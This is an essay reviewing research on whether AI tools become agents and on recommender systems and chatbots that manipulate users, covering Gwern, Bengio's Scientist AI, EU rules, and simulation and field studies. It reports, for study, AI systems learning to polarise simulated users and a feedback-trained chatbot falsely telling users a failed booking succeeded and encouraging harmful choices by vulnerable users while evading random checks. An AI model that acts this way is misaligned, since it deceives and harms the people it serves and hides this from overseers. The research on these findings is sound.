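In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute recast the proposed tool as a "planning Oracle", a system that makes plans and reports them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, lists several ways such reports can go wrong. A summary may leave out an important drawback or present a suggestion in the most attractive light, and people check a system less as they come to trust it.

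Gwern mainly argues that AI tools become agents, for two reasons. The first is economic. If a person's checks take up half the time needed for each financial trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading, so firms have a strong incentive to remove the person. The second is that a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after it began playing against itself.

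One of Gwern's examples is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video to a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE. In a 2019 talk, the lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system accounted for the later effects of its recommendations, and the author said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The author was contrasting this with recommending familiar content, so the aim may have been to broaden people's tastes. But a system that can lead users to a different state can also lead them to one they would not have chosen. Pursuing better results was enough to lead YouTube to build an agent, whether or not it wanted one.

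Gwern also disputes Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, which he calls a "secret agent". He assumes that Google constantly tests versions of the service to increase its use. Drivers who follow its directions also change the traffic that it then measures. The hidden objective would be visits and advertising revenue, though Gwern infers this from Google's business and does not document it for Maps. If he is right, the agent is partly the company. An operator that tries many versions and keeps the one people use most can produce much the same result as reinforcement learning, even if no version of the software plans anything. Gwern's assumption that a tool ultimately serves its operator contradicts Karnofsky's assumption that it serves its user.

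Karnofsky later gave up much of the argument. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools. He added that deep learning had made it very hard to see how a system reached its results, and that he had noticed no AI researchers relying on the distinction. He still thought tools had some potential. His reasons for the change all concern whether people can build a transparent tool, and leave open whether it would serve its user.

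Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, thought that very capable AI need not take the form of a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) criticises earlier work for picturing advanced AI as a mind that pursues its own goals, and proposes thinking of it as a collection of services that perform tasks. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that agents would be among the products on offer but would not be central. This describes today's recommenders fairly well, as they are bounded services that do one job. But on a site funded by advertising, the service's paying client is the advertiser. A recommender can stay within its task, never seek power and perform well for the advertiser while taking up an evening that the viewer would rather have spent on something else.

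### A system with no preferences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the objective itself by building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, favoring simpler theories and those under which the data are more likely. Another part would estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true, averaging over the theories. In principle, each question would have one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

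Bengio and colleagues hold that agency has three parts: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world), and goal-directedness. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they discuss, mainly loss of human control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have few affordances and no goals.

Their test for a goal is whether a system prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. A program that has only learned to estimate how likely a photograph is to show a cat has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers artificially counted cats twice as much as dogs.

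By this test, the goal of a recommender that ranks posts by a weighted sum lies in the operator's weights, because the models that predict likes and replies need not prefer any outcome. Without the weights, the recommender would still produce probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a viewer will finish a video and a 30% chance that they will regret it, but somebody would have to decide how to use them.

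Bengio and colleagues also address predictions that make themselves true. A published election forecast, for example, can change how people vote. They propose asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence. A recommender, by contrast, has to account for its own influence, because its operator needs to know how long someone will watch a video if the recommender shows it to them.

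The Scientist AI is meant to give accurate answers, not to serve anyone's interests in particular. This protects users only as long as nobody adds a goal afterwards. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the system to write tailored propaganda, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what would achieve a goal and then doing it. An operator could also rebuild the recommender, with better predictions, by asking the system which video would keep each viewer watching longest. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to block answers that are too likely to cause harm. Someone would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much is acceptable, so they say that technical measures need laws and regulation alongside them.

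Honest advice that suits the user's wishes may not be enough to protect users either. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a system built to satisfy people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because people with fewer and simpler wishes are easier to satisfy. The system wouldn't need to seek power or deceive anyone to do this. They claim that this outcome is inevitable, which is much stronger than claiming that it is possible. But they do identify an assumption behind every version of the safe adviser, that users' wishes stay fixed while the adviser works to satisfy them.

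### What current rules measure

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly measure capability. A developer sets thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Under these frameworks, a model's agency matters only to the extent that it adds to what the model can do.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models on persuasion as well as on weapons, hacking and autonomy. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked risks and left it to other measures, such as restrictions on using its products for political campaigning. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs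 and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.

Google DeepMind's threshold could cover a highly persuasive chatbot that never acts by itself. But both frameworks are for the most advanced AI models, so they don't cover a specialised video ranker, even at Google, which runs YouTube. Google DeepMind's threshold is also framed around misuse, which is a different problem from a recommender that works as its operator intended but at the viewer's expense.

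The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar gap. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A recommender that can only rank videos is not a general-purpose model, so the code does not cover it, however much computing its operator used to train it.

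Some risk analysts classify manipulation under agency instead. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, lists persuasion in its chapter on agency, next to deception and self-proliferation. It lists autonomy, meaning freedom to act without full human supervision, separately. An assessor who used that chapter only for systems that carry out tasks might never check whether a plain answer service steers its readers.

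The EU's Digital Services Act bases its strictest duties on how many users a service has. These duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, children, and people's physical and mental well-being, and must consider how their recommenders contribute to them. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user, and pay for yearly independent audits.

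Neither agency nor capability matters for these duties. A crude list of popular videos with 50 million users is subject to them, but a far more skilful recommender with 5 million is subject only to some of the act's lighter rules. Reach is a sensible measure of how many people a bad objective could affect, but not of whether the objective is bad.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, depends on technique and effect. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

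The ban can apply to a system with little agency. The act's definition of AI covers "varying levels of autonomy" and mentions recommendations as a typical output. According to the act's preamble, the company doesn't have to intend the harm, and harm that builds up over time also counts. This makes the ban the closest legal counterpart to Crook's idea of an adversarial system.

The prohibition would still be hard to apply to a recommender that only maximises watch time. For the viewer who planned to watch for 30 minutes and watched for 75, a regulator would have to show that the recommender used a prohibited technique and that the viewer would otherwise have stopped. One late night is probably not significant harm. A year of them might be, but the regulator would then have to separate the recommender's effect from other causes. The preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices,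 such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The Digital Services Act is the most likely to apply to a capable recommender with little agency, provided the platform is large. The AI Act's ban also covers smaller platforms, but only once someone can prove the technique and the harm. A developer's framework would be more likely to cover a persuasive answer service than a recommender, if the developer tracks manipulation at all.

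### Placing real systems on a grid

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, and its examples help separate agency from capability. In the grid below, agency means starting actions and carrying out a series of steps without a person prompting each one, and capability means how much a system can bring about by any means.

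| | Less agency | More agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capability** | A program that recognises handwritten digits | A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty |
| **More capability** | YouTube's recommender | A Waymo driverless taxi |

Chan and colleagues might move YouTube's recommender to the right, because its training rewards long-run results. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, would stay on the left. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually consider it an agent, since it only makes predictions. It is also highly capable, so by the grid's definitions it shares a cell with the recommender. But AlphaFold's training rewarded correct shapes, which are what biologists want, whereas a recommender trained on watch time gets more reward when people stay longer than they meant to. Changing the reward could remove that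 conflict with users' intentions without moving the recommender to another cell.

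## What mathematical models and simulations show

A recommender can learn to change its users without any information about harm. Suppose a system earns one point per click and repeatedly shows a user one of two items. Item A always has a 0.5 chance of a click. Item B has a 0.2 chance the first time, but seeing it changes the user, so its chance is 0.7 every time after that.

| Showings the system plans for | Expected clicks from A | Expected clicks from B |
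|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

A system that plans one or two showings ahead picks A, but if it plans three or more ahead, it picks B and changes the user. The items, user and objective are the same in every row, so longer planning alone produces the manipulation. Discounting later clicks prevents this only if the discount is steep. Over an unlimited series of showings, the system picks B whenever each click counts for more than 0.6 times the one before, and the music recommender described earlier used 0.9.

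The arithmetic is the same whatever B is, but whether "manipulation" is the right word depends on B. Most people would use it if B is a series of conspiracy videos, whereas jazz would be an acquired taste.

### How far ahead a system plans

Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Suppose a system can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another, and each reward reflects the person's preferences at that moment, as a click does. If the average reward per step after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the switch. A large initial loss only means that the system takes longer to make it up. In one of their examples, a system loses 100 points for showing conspiracy theories to a man called Bob while he still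 dislikes them, but gains 100 each time once he believes them, so influencing him gives a higher total reward from the third step on.

Planning further ahead gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to make up any reward it loses by doing so. But it also makes the system avoid harm that lowers its later rewards, as in the earlier example of the regretted video. A short-sighted system does not account for the trust it loses through clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

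### Predictions that change what they predict

A recommender that predicts someone will like cooking videos will show them cooking videos, and they may come to like cooking as a result. Ammann discusses this problem in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. A predictor can improve by learning more from past data about what people will do anyway, or by steering people towards behaviour it can predict. An AI assistant might get better at guessing its owner's wishes by narrowing the owner's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. Ammann calls such a change illegitimate if it seriously impedes the person's ability to direct or correct it. Ammann also uses Hardt and colleagues' term "performative power" for how far a company can steer its users.

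In a comment on Ammann's essay, a researcher who had worked on simulations of preference change objected that most recommenders maximise only the immediate response, so they do not optimise for making people predictable. Clickbait may even make people less predictable. Recommenders do tend to narrow what people watch, but this can be unintended, as it was when television changed people's habits. Ammann largely agreed, and replied that some of the pressure comes from the economy around the recommender.

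*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how outside pressure can make a short-sighted system behave as if it planned ahead. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own outputs cause. A news recommender could drive away readers who are hard to predict, or change what the remaining readers like. Either would raise its accuracy, which creates an incentive, but that incentive stays hidden if the learner gets no feedback on the later effects of its choices.

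To find out when such an incentive comes into play, Krueger and colleagues built a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an agent half a point more in the current round and a full point less in the next. The researchers set the agents to maximize only the current round's reward, so the agents should defect, and with ordinary training they did. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to increase its reward in the next round, which this setting was supposed to rule out.

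The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, agents now often cooperated. Each agent still optimized only for the current round, but those that had happened to cooperate earlier had better scores when the method compared them, so it copied them. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed even without population-based training. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time despite being set to ignore the future.

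Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article on a topic always made a reader more interested in that topic, and readers became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small network trained to predict clicks. Adding population-based training with 20 learners made it more accurate sooner, but also made the readership change faster and readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners with over 60% accuracy; below that, the method produced less change than ordinary training. In this simulation, the amount of change therefore depended on the learners' capability as well as the incentive.

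Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made, largely fixed the problem in the game but not on the news site. This is worrying for real platforms because companies also compare versions of a recommender and keep the ones that perform best. These small-scale experiments give some support to Gwern's suspicion that such testing can act like an agent.

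### A recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studies political recommendations, beginning with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect a system's choices to the things they affect and finally to its reward. The diagram includes the user's actual interests, which the system never observes, as well as recorded clicks. For example, Alice and Bob have each clicked on three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends were in the pictures. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

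Designers want each recommendation to earn reward by getting a click. But the diagram also contains a path from the recommendation through the user's interests to later clicks and more reward. If a system can gain reward along this path, it could learn user tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system actually exploits tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations had they been unable to affect users' interests. This definition does not depend on what, if anything, the system thinks.

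They then trained a Q-learning recommender on five kinds of simulated user. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Each right-wing article made this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. This effect was based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can harden people's opinions.

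The recommender developed a three-phase strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half, it had made these users more left-wing, and it got clicks by showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they already liked. The same phases appeared with kinds of users that were not included in training.

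This could increase clicks. If the strongly left-wing user never changed, showing them only left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. If the user reached the maximum halfway through, the last 15 recommendations alone would get about 11, on top of any clicks from the first half.

A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. In this simulation, an operator could have avoided systematic tampering with little loss of reward, but repeated training kept producing it. The comparison is also relevant to Crook's third condition, that the harm depends on properties such as learning and flexibility. The tampering strategy depended on detecting which way each user leaned, which a fixed ranking could not have done.

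Researchers had already proposed remedies for systems that tamper with their own rewards, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that these do not transfer to recommenders that change their users' interests. A system that tampers with its reward changes the rule that scores it, whereas these recommenders change the person who clicks and still earn one point per click. Several of the remedies require the system's observations to carry no information about the thing it might tamper with, but a recommender needs information about its users' interests to be useful. Another remedy is to score recommendations against a fixed model of the user's tastes. That removes the reward for changing people, but anyone who develops an interest in politics independently keeps getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

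### Chatbots that learn whom to mislead

Training an answer service on users' ratings creates a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a small language model, which had already had safety training, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the model lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

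In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Random checks could also miss the problem, since a sample of 100 conversations with different users would have about a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

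Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios, but in others it led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated users plausibly represent a minority of real people, and some people probably do reward bad advice. But a chatbot might not identify such people as easily outside the simulation, because the researchers had hints of gullibility or dependence written into the vulnerable users' descriptions.

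### Estimating and penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way for operators to check, before releasing a recommender, whether it would change users' preferences. They trained a network to estimate the preferences behind users' choices, using records of what an earlier recommender had shown users and what those users had chosen. To test a new recommender, the network simulates a user's choice from the new recommender's first list, adds that choice to the user's history, and repeats this for later lists.

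An operator also has to decide which changes in users' preferences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggested defining some "safe shifts" and treating large departures from them as suspicious. As reference points, they used the preferences people started with and the preferences people would develop if recommendations were random, a change they call "natural preference shifts". A recommender trained with their penalty has to show items that people would value by these two standards as well as by their current preferences.

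The method was tested on simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten choices each. The users chose less randomly if their preferences moved to certain points, which gave a recommender a reason to move them there. For each of the three standards, the table gives the total value of the items chosen in one history, averaged over 1,000 histories. The last column is the sum of the three averages.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
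|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but it led people to items to which they would earlier have given a slightly negative value. With the penalty, planning ahead gave the best total instead of the worst. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight. YouTube's engineers would probably call it enormous, since they reported a 0.21% gain in satisfaction as a success. An operator could choose a smaller penalty, but that would presumably protect users less.

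For these results, the researchers trained and scored the recommenders using the simulated users' true behaviour, which no operator has. When they used the network's estimates instead, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one. But the estimated total for the unpenalised system was 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so the estimates were most inflated for the system that it was most important to detect.

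The idea of natural preferences is also debatable, because someone using an app full of random posts is not living as they would without the app. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* lists other comparisons, including a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. The choice of comparison could determine whether a given change counts as harmful.

### When nobody's preferences change

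A feed can serve people badly without changing them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a bowl of crisps at a party. The host may refill the empty bowl to be kind, while the guest who emptied it hopes the host will take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts to the current item and a reflective self that thinks ahead. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The platform tries to make users happy, not to earn a profit, but it can observe only how long they stay.

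Four quantities determine what happens. An item is worth *v* on average while the reflective self is interested, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability *q*. The impulsive self takes another with probability *p*, whatever the reflective self wants. The model's creators call *p* "moreishness". The averages for someone who visits are:

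Items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the time the user wants to spend, and the second covers the time after that. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
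| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the length of a visit. One also doubles its value while the other eliminates it, but the platform records ten items in both cases. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

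Content that appeals to impulse can also be more enjoyable, so some moreishness can benefit the user. Suppose *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. A visit is then worth most to the user, 6 points, when *p* is 0.5. But visits keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.9, when they last nearly 14 items and are worth nothing to the user.

In this model, a mismatch between the objective and the user's wishes is enough to make a feed worse for its users, even without long-term planning, changed preferences or ill will. Capability matters only because a platform that is better at finding moreish content will lengthen visits more. The model also gives reason to doubt Crook's fourth condition, that recognising the system would prevent or reduce the harm. The reflective self knows exactly how the feed will affect the user, so it can avoid visits that would do more harm than good, but it can't make the user leave on time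 once they have started scrolling. Real people predict these effects less well, so they may also make visits that leave them worse off.

### Manipulation without intent, and changes people welcome

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* examines four possible criteria for manipulation by a system whose designers did not intend it:

- *Incentive*, in the sense given earlier: this is not sufficient by itself, because training may never find the strategy.
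- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it is planning how its influence will serve its objective. One test is whether it would change its behaviour if its actions affected people differently.
- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. If they know and agree, the paper calls it persuasion, and if they know but do not agree, coercion. Klenk, as described earlier, rejects this requirement.
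- *Harm*: the person would have been better off, on balance, if the system had not acted as it did.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender meets the first criterion and arguably the second, since its polarising strategy depends on users responding in a particular way. Simulations are much less useful for the other two criteria, because a simulated reader has no awareness for a system to evade and no life that could get worse.

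Treating every influence as manipulation would avoid these problems, but it would also class a maths tutor's teaching as manipulation. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that systems need to learn which changes people welcome. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may like a film and wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because so many dishes contain them. If item B in the opening example were a mushroom recipe, that researcher might welcome being shown it repeatedly.

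On this view, penalising every "unnatural" change is a mistake. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would affect someone could ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers what to expect. It could also show people its estimate of their preferences and let them correct it. But they concede that a system could get around these safeguards by changing people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, though how easily a recommender could change them is unknown.

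No simple formula seems to settle which of a person's preferences should count when those preferences change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight formulas and found problems with all of them. A system that serves people's original preferences can stop them from growing, while one that serves their final preferences can reshape those preferences first. The most cautious formula allows a system to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as well off as if it did nothing. In many cases, this prevents the system from acting at all. The researchers still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people manage to help each other without a theory of which preferences should count.

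### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated user has exactly the weaknesses its programmer gave it. Krueger's simulated readers always become more interested in what they see, Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisans harden their views when they encounter the other side, and Carroll's users become easier to serve at certain points. These simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and exploit such weaknesses, but they cannot show how many real people have them, how long the effects last, or whether anyone's health or work suffers.

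Most simulated users also do not resist recommendations. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), some users click less when their opinions drift. Those who click at a fixed rate drift furthest, while those who steadily click less return to their original views. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users who keep reducing their clicks eventually stop clicking altogether and lose whatever they enjoyed. Both models are consistent with Crook's claim that recognition protects people, but they assume that users can tell how far their opinions have moved. Much of the dispute is about whether real users can do this.

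Some recent work tests parts of these models on real people. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which a recommender told listeners whether they would like a piece of music before they heard it. The predictions influenced their ratings, especially when they trusted the recommender. This supports the basic assumption that recommendations can affect how much people like things, but ratings given just after a song don't show a lasting change in taste.

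Finding a long-term strategy is also harder on a real platform than in a 30-step simulation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are rare and delayed, and that any one recommendation is only partly responsible for them. The paper describes a model that used one day's behaviour to predict which infrequent users would become regular ones. Given one user who did and one who did not, it scored the first higher about 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That signal is weak, but perhaps useful across millions of people. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content were better predictors than the amount of content people saw. So at least on this platform, pursuing long-term use need not mean narrowing people's tastes.

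Even a lasting change in behaviour is hard to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform temporarily promoted certain videos. After the promotion ended, engagement stayed higher, including with videos that had not been promoted. A simulation of preference change would predict a similar result, but the researchers attribute the effect mainly to the recommender, which had learned from the extra clicks what people already liked. They also examine whether the promotion instead worked as a kind of advertising and changed the viewers themselves.

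## What users say they want and what they notice

Researchers can learn what users want by asking them (stated preferences) or by watching what they do (revealed preferences). If the two always matched, a recommender that maximised clicks would also give users what they say they want, and few users would act against their own goals.

### Asking people about their own Twitter feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared users' answers about tweets with Twitter's ranking of them in February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and covered the page so the person could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts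 the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Angry tweets get more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow angry accounts. The chronological list already reflects those choices, so any extra anger in the ranked list comes from the algorithm. The table gives the average difference between the two lists in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

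| Ranked tweets compared with the newest tweets | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted more like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and they left readers thinking slightly worse of the other side. Readers felt a little happier but also angrier. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since Twitter tests its algorithms on whether users come back.

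Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly above the newest tweets, and only its political choices did worse. But 0.06 is a small gain over an unranked list, and Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they valued, particularly in politics. This is some evidence of a mismatch between the algorithm's objective and what users wanted. It is much weaker evidence of harm in Crook's sense, because seeing an unwanted tweet is much less serious than failing an exam.

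The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating twenty tweets one by one is unlike scrolling. The algorithm had also influenced the chronological list, because Twitter had suggested accounts to follow and rewarded certain kinds of tweet over the years. The comparison may therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

### What a feed built on answers would contain

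Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, −1 if the reader did not and 0 if the reader was indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's.

Nearly all the drop in partisanship, however, came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that follows people's answers could therefore show them more of what they already believe. The researchers also tried breaking ties against hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side, presumably because a three-point scale produces so many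 ties. Both feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's algorithm, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to pick.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but they had not engaged more with reliable sources while scrolling.

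Twenty of the participants then arranged posts into an ideal feed for an invented user, such as an undecided 18-year-old. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds were about as politically mixed as one ranked by the posts' original engagement. Kim and colleagues take this mix as a sign that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers.

Participants in the two studies had different tasks, which may explain why the results disagree. Milli's participants judged tweets for themselves, while Kim's arranged a feed for somebody else from fifteen posts that the researchers had chosen to cover both sides. People may well choose a more balanced feed for a stranger than for themselves.

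Kim and colleagues' study also can't show how common the gap between clicks and answers is, because they wanted to interview people who had one and excluded the four who did not. Their threshold for a gap was low, too. Ten coins spread over eight posts is an average of 1.25 each, so someone who gave a dubious kind of post one coin had hardly rejected it. Yet they counted a gap if that person had engaged with such a post during the one-minute scroll.

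### How much use people would rather avoid

Neither study measured time spent on these apps, which is what most worries people about them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured it in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app on their Android phones that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

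The economists offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, and in the following three weeks it was 12 minutes lower. So part of the use was habit, since using the apps less in one month made people use them less in the next.

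A separate random draw gave some participants the option of setting daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit once they reached it. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits in place until the end of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. The one-day delay made this a test of self-control, because someone who set a limit on Monday was restricting their use on Tuesday. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

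In the economists' model, a self-control problem means using more now than one would have chosen in advance. They assumed that the limits removed the problem completely, which puts its direct effect at 22 minutes a day. Extra use today also strengthens the habit, which raises later use. With that included, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day in the model, or 31% of use. The assumption is cautious because the limits probably left some of the problem in place. Most of the alternatives the economists tried gave larger figures. The estimate also depends on simplifications, such as habits that fade at a constant rate.

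Participants varied widely around this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They value the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20 billion a year across all American social media users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can overuse an app and still be better off with it than without it. The group with the bonus scored slightly higher on a measure of well-being (0.09 standard deviations), mainly because of better concentration. Happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

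The participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos became dominant in many feeds. The surveys guided them through setting limits, so an app that only offered limits would probably have had less effect. The experiment is even more limited as evidence about recommenders, because it changed what people earned and what they could block but did not change the ranking. Its totals also include messages from friends and ordinary web browsing. It is good evidence that people use these apps more than they would choose to, but it provides almost no evidence of how much of that use a learned ranking causes.

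### What "addiction" measures

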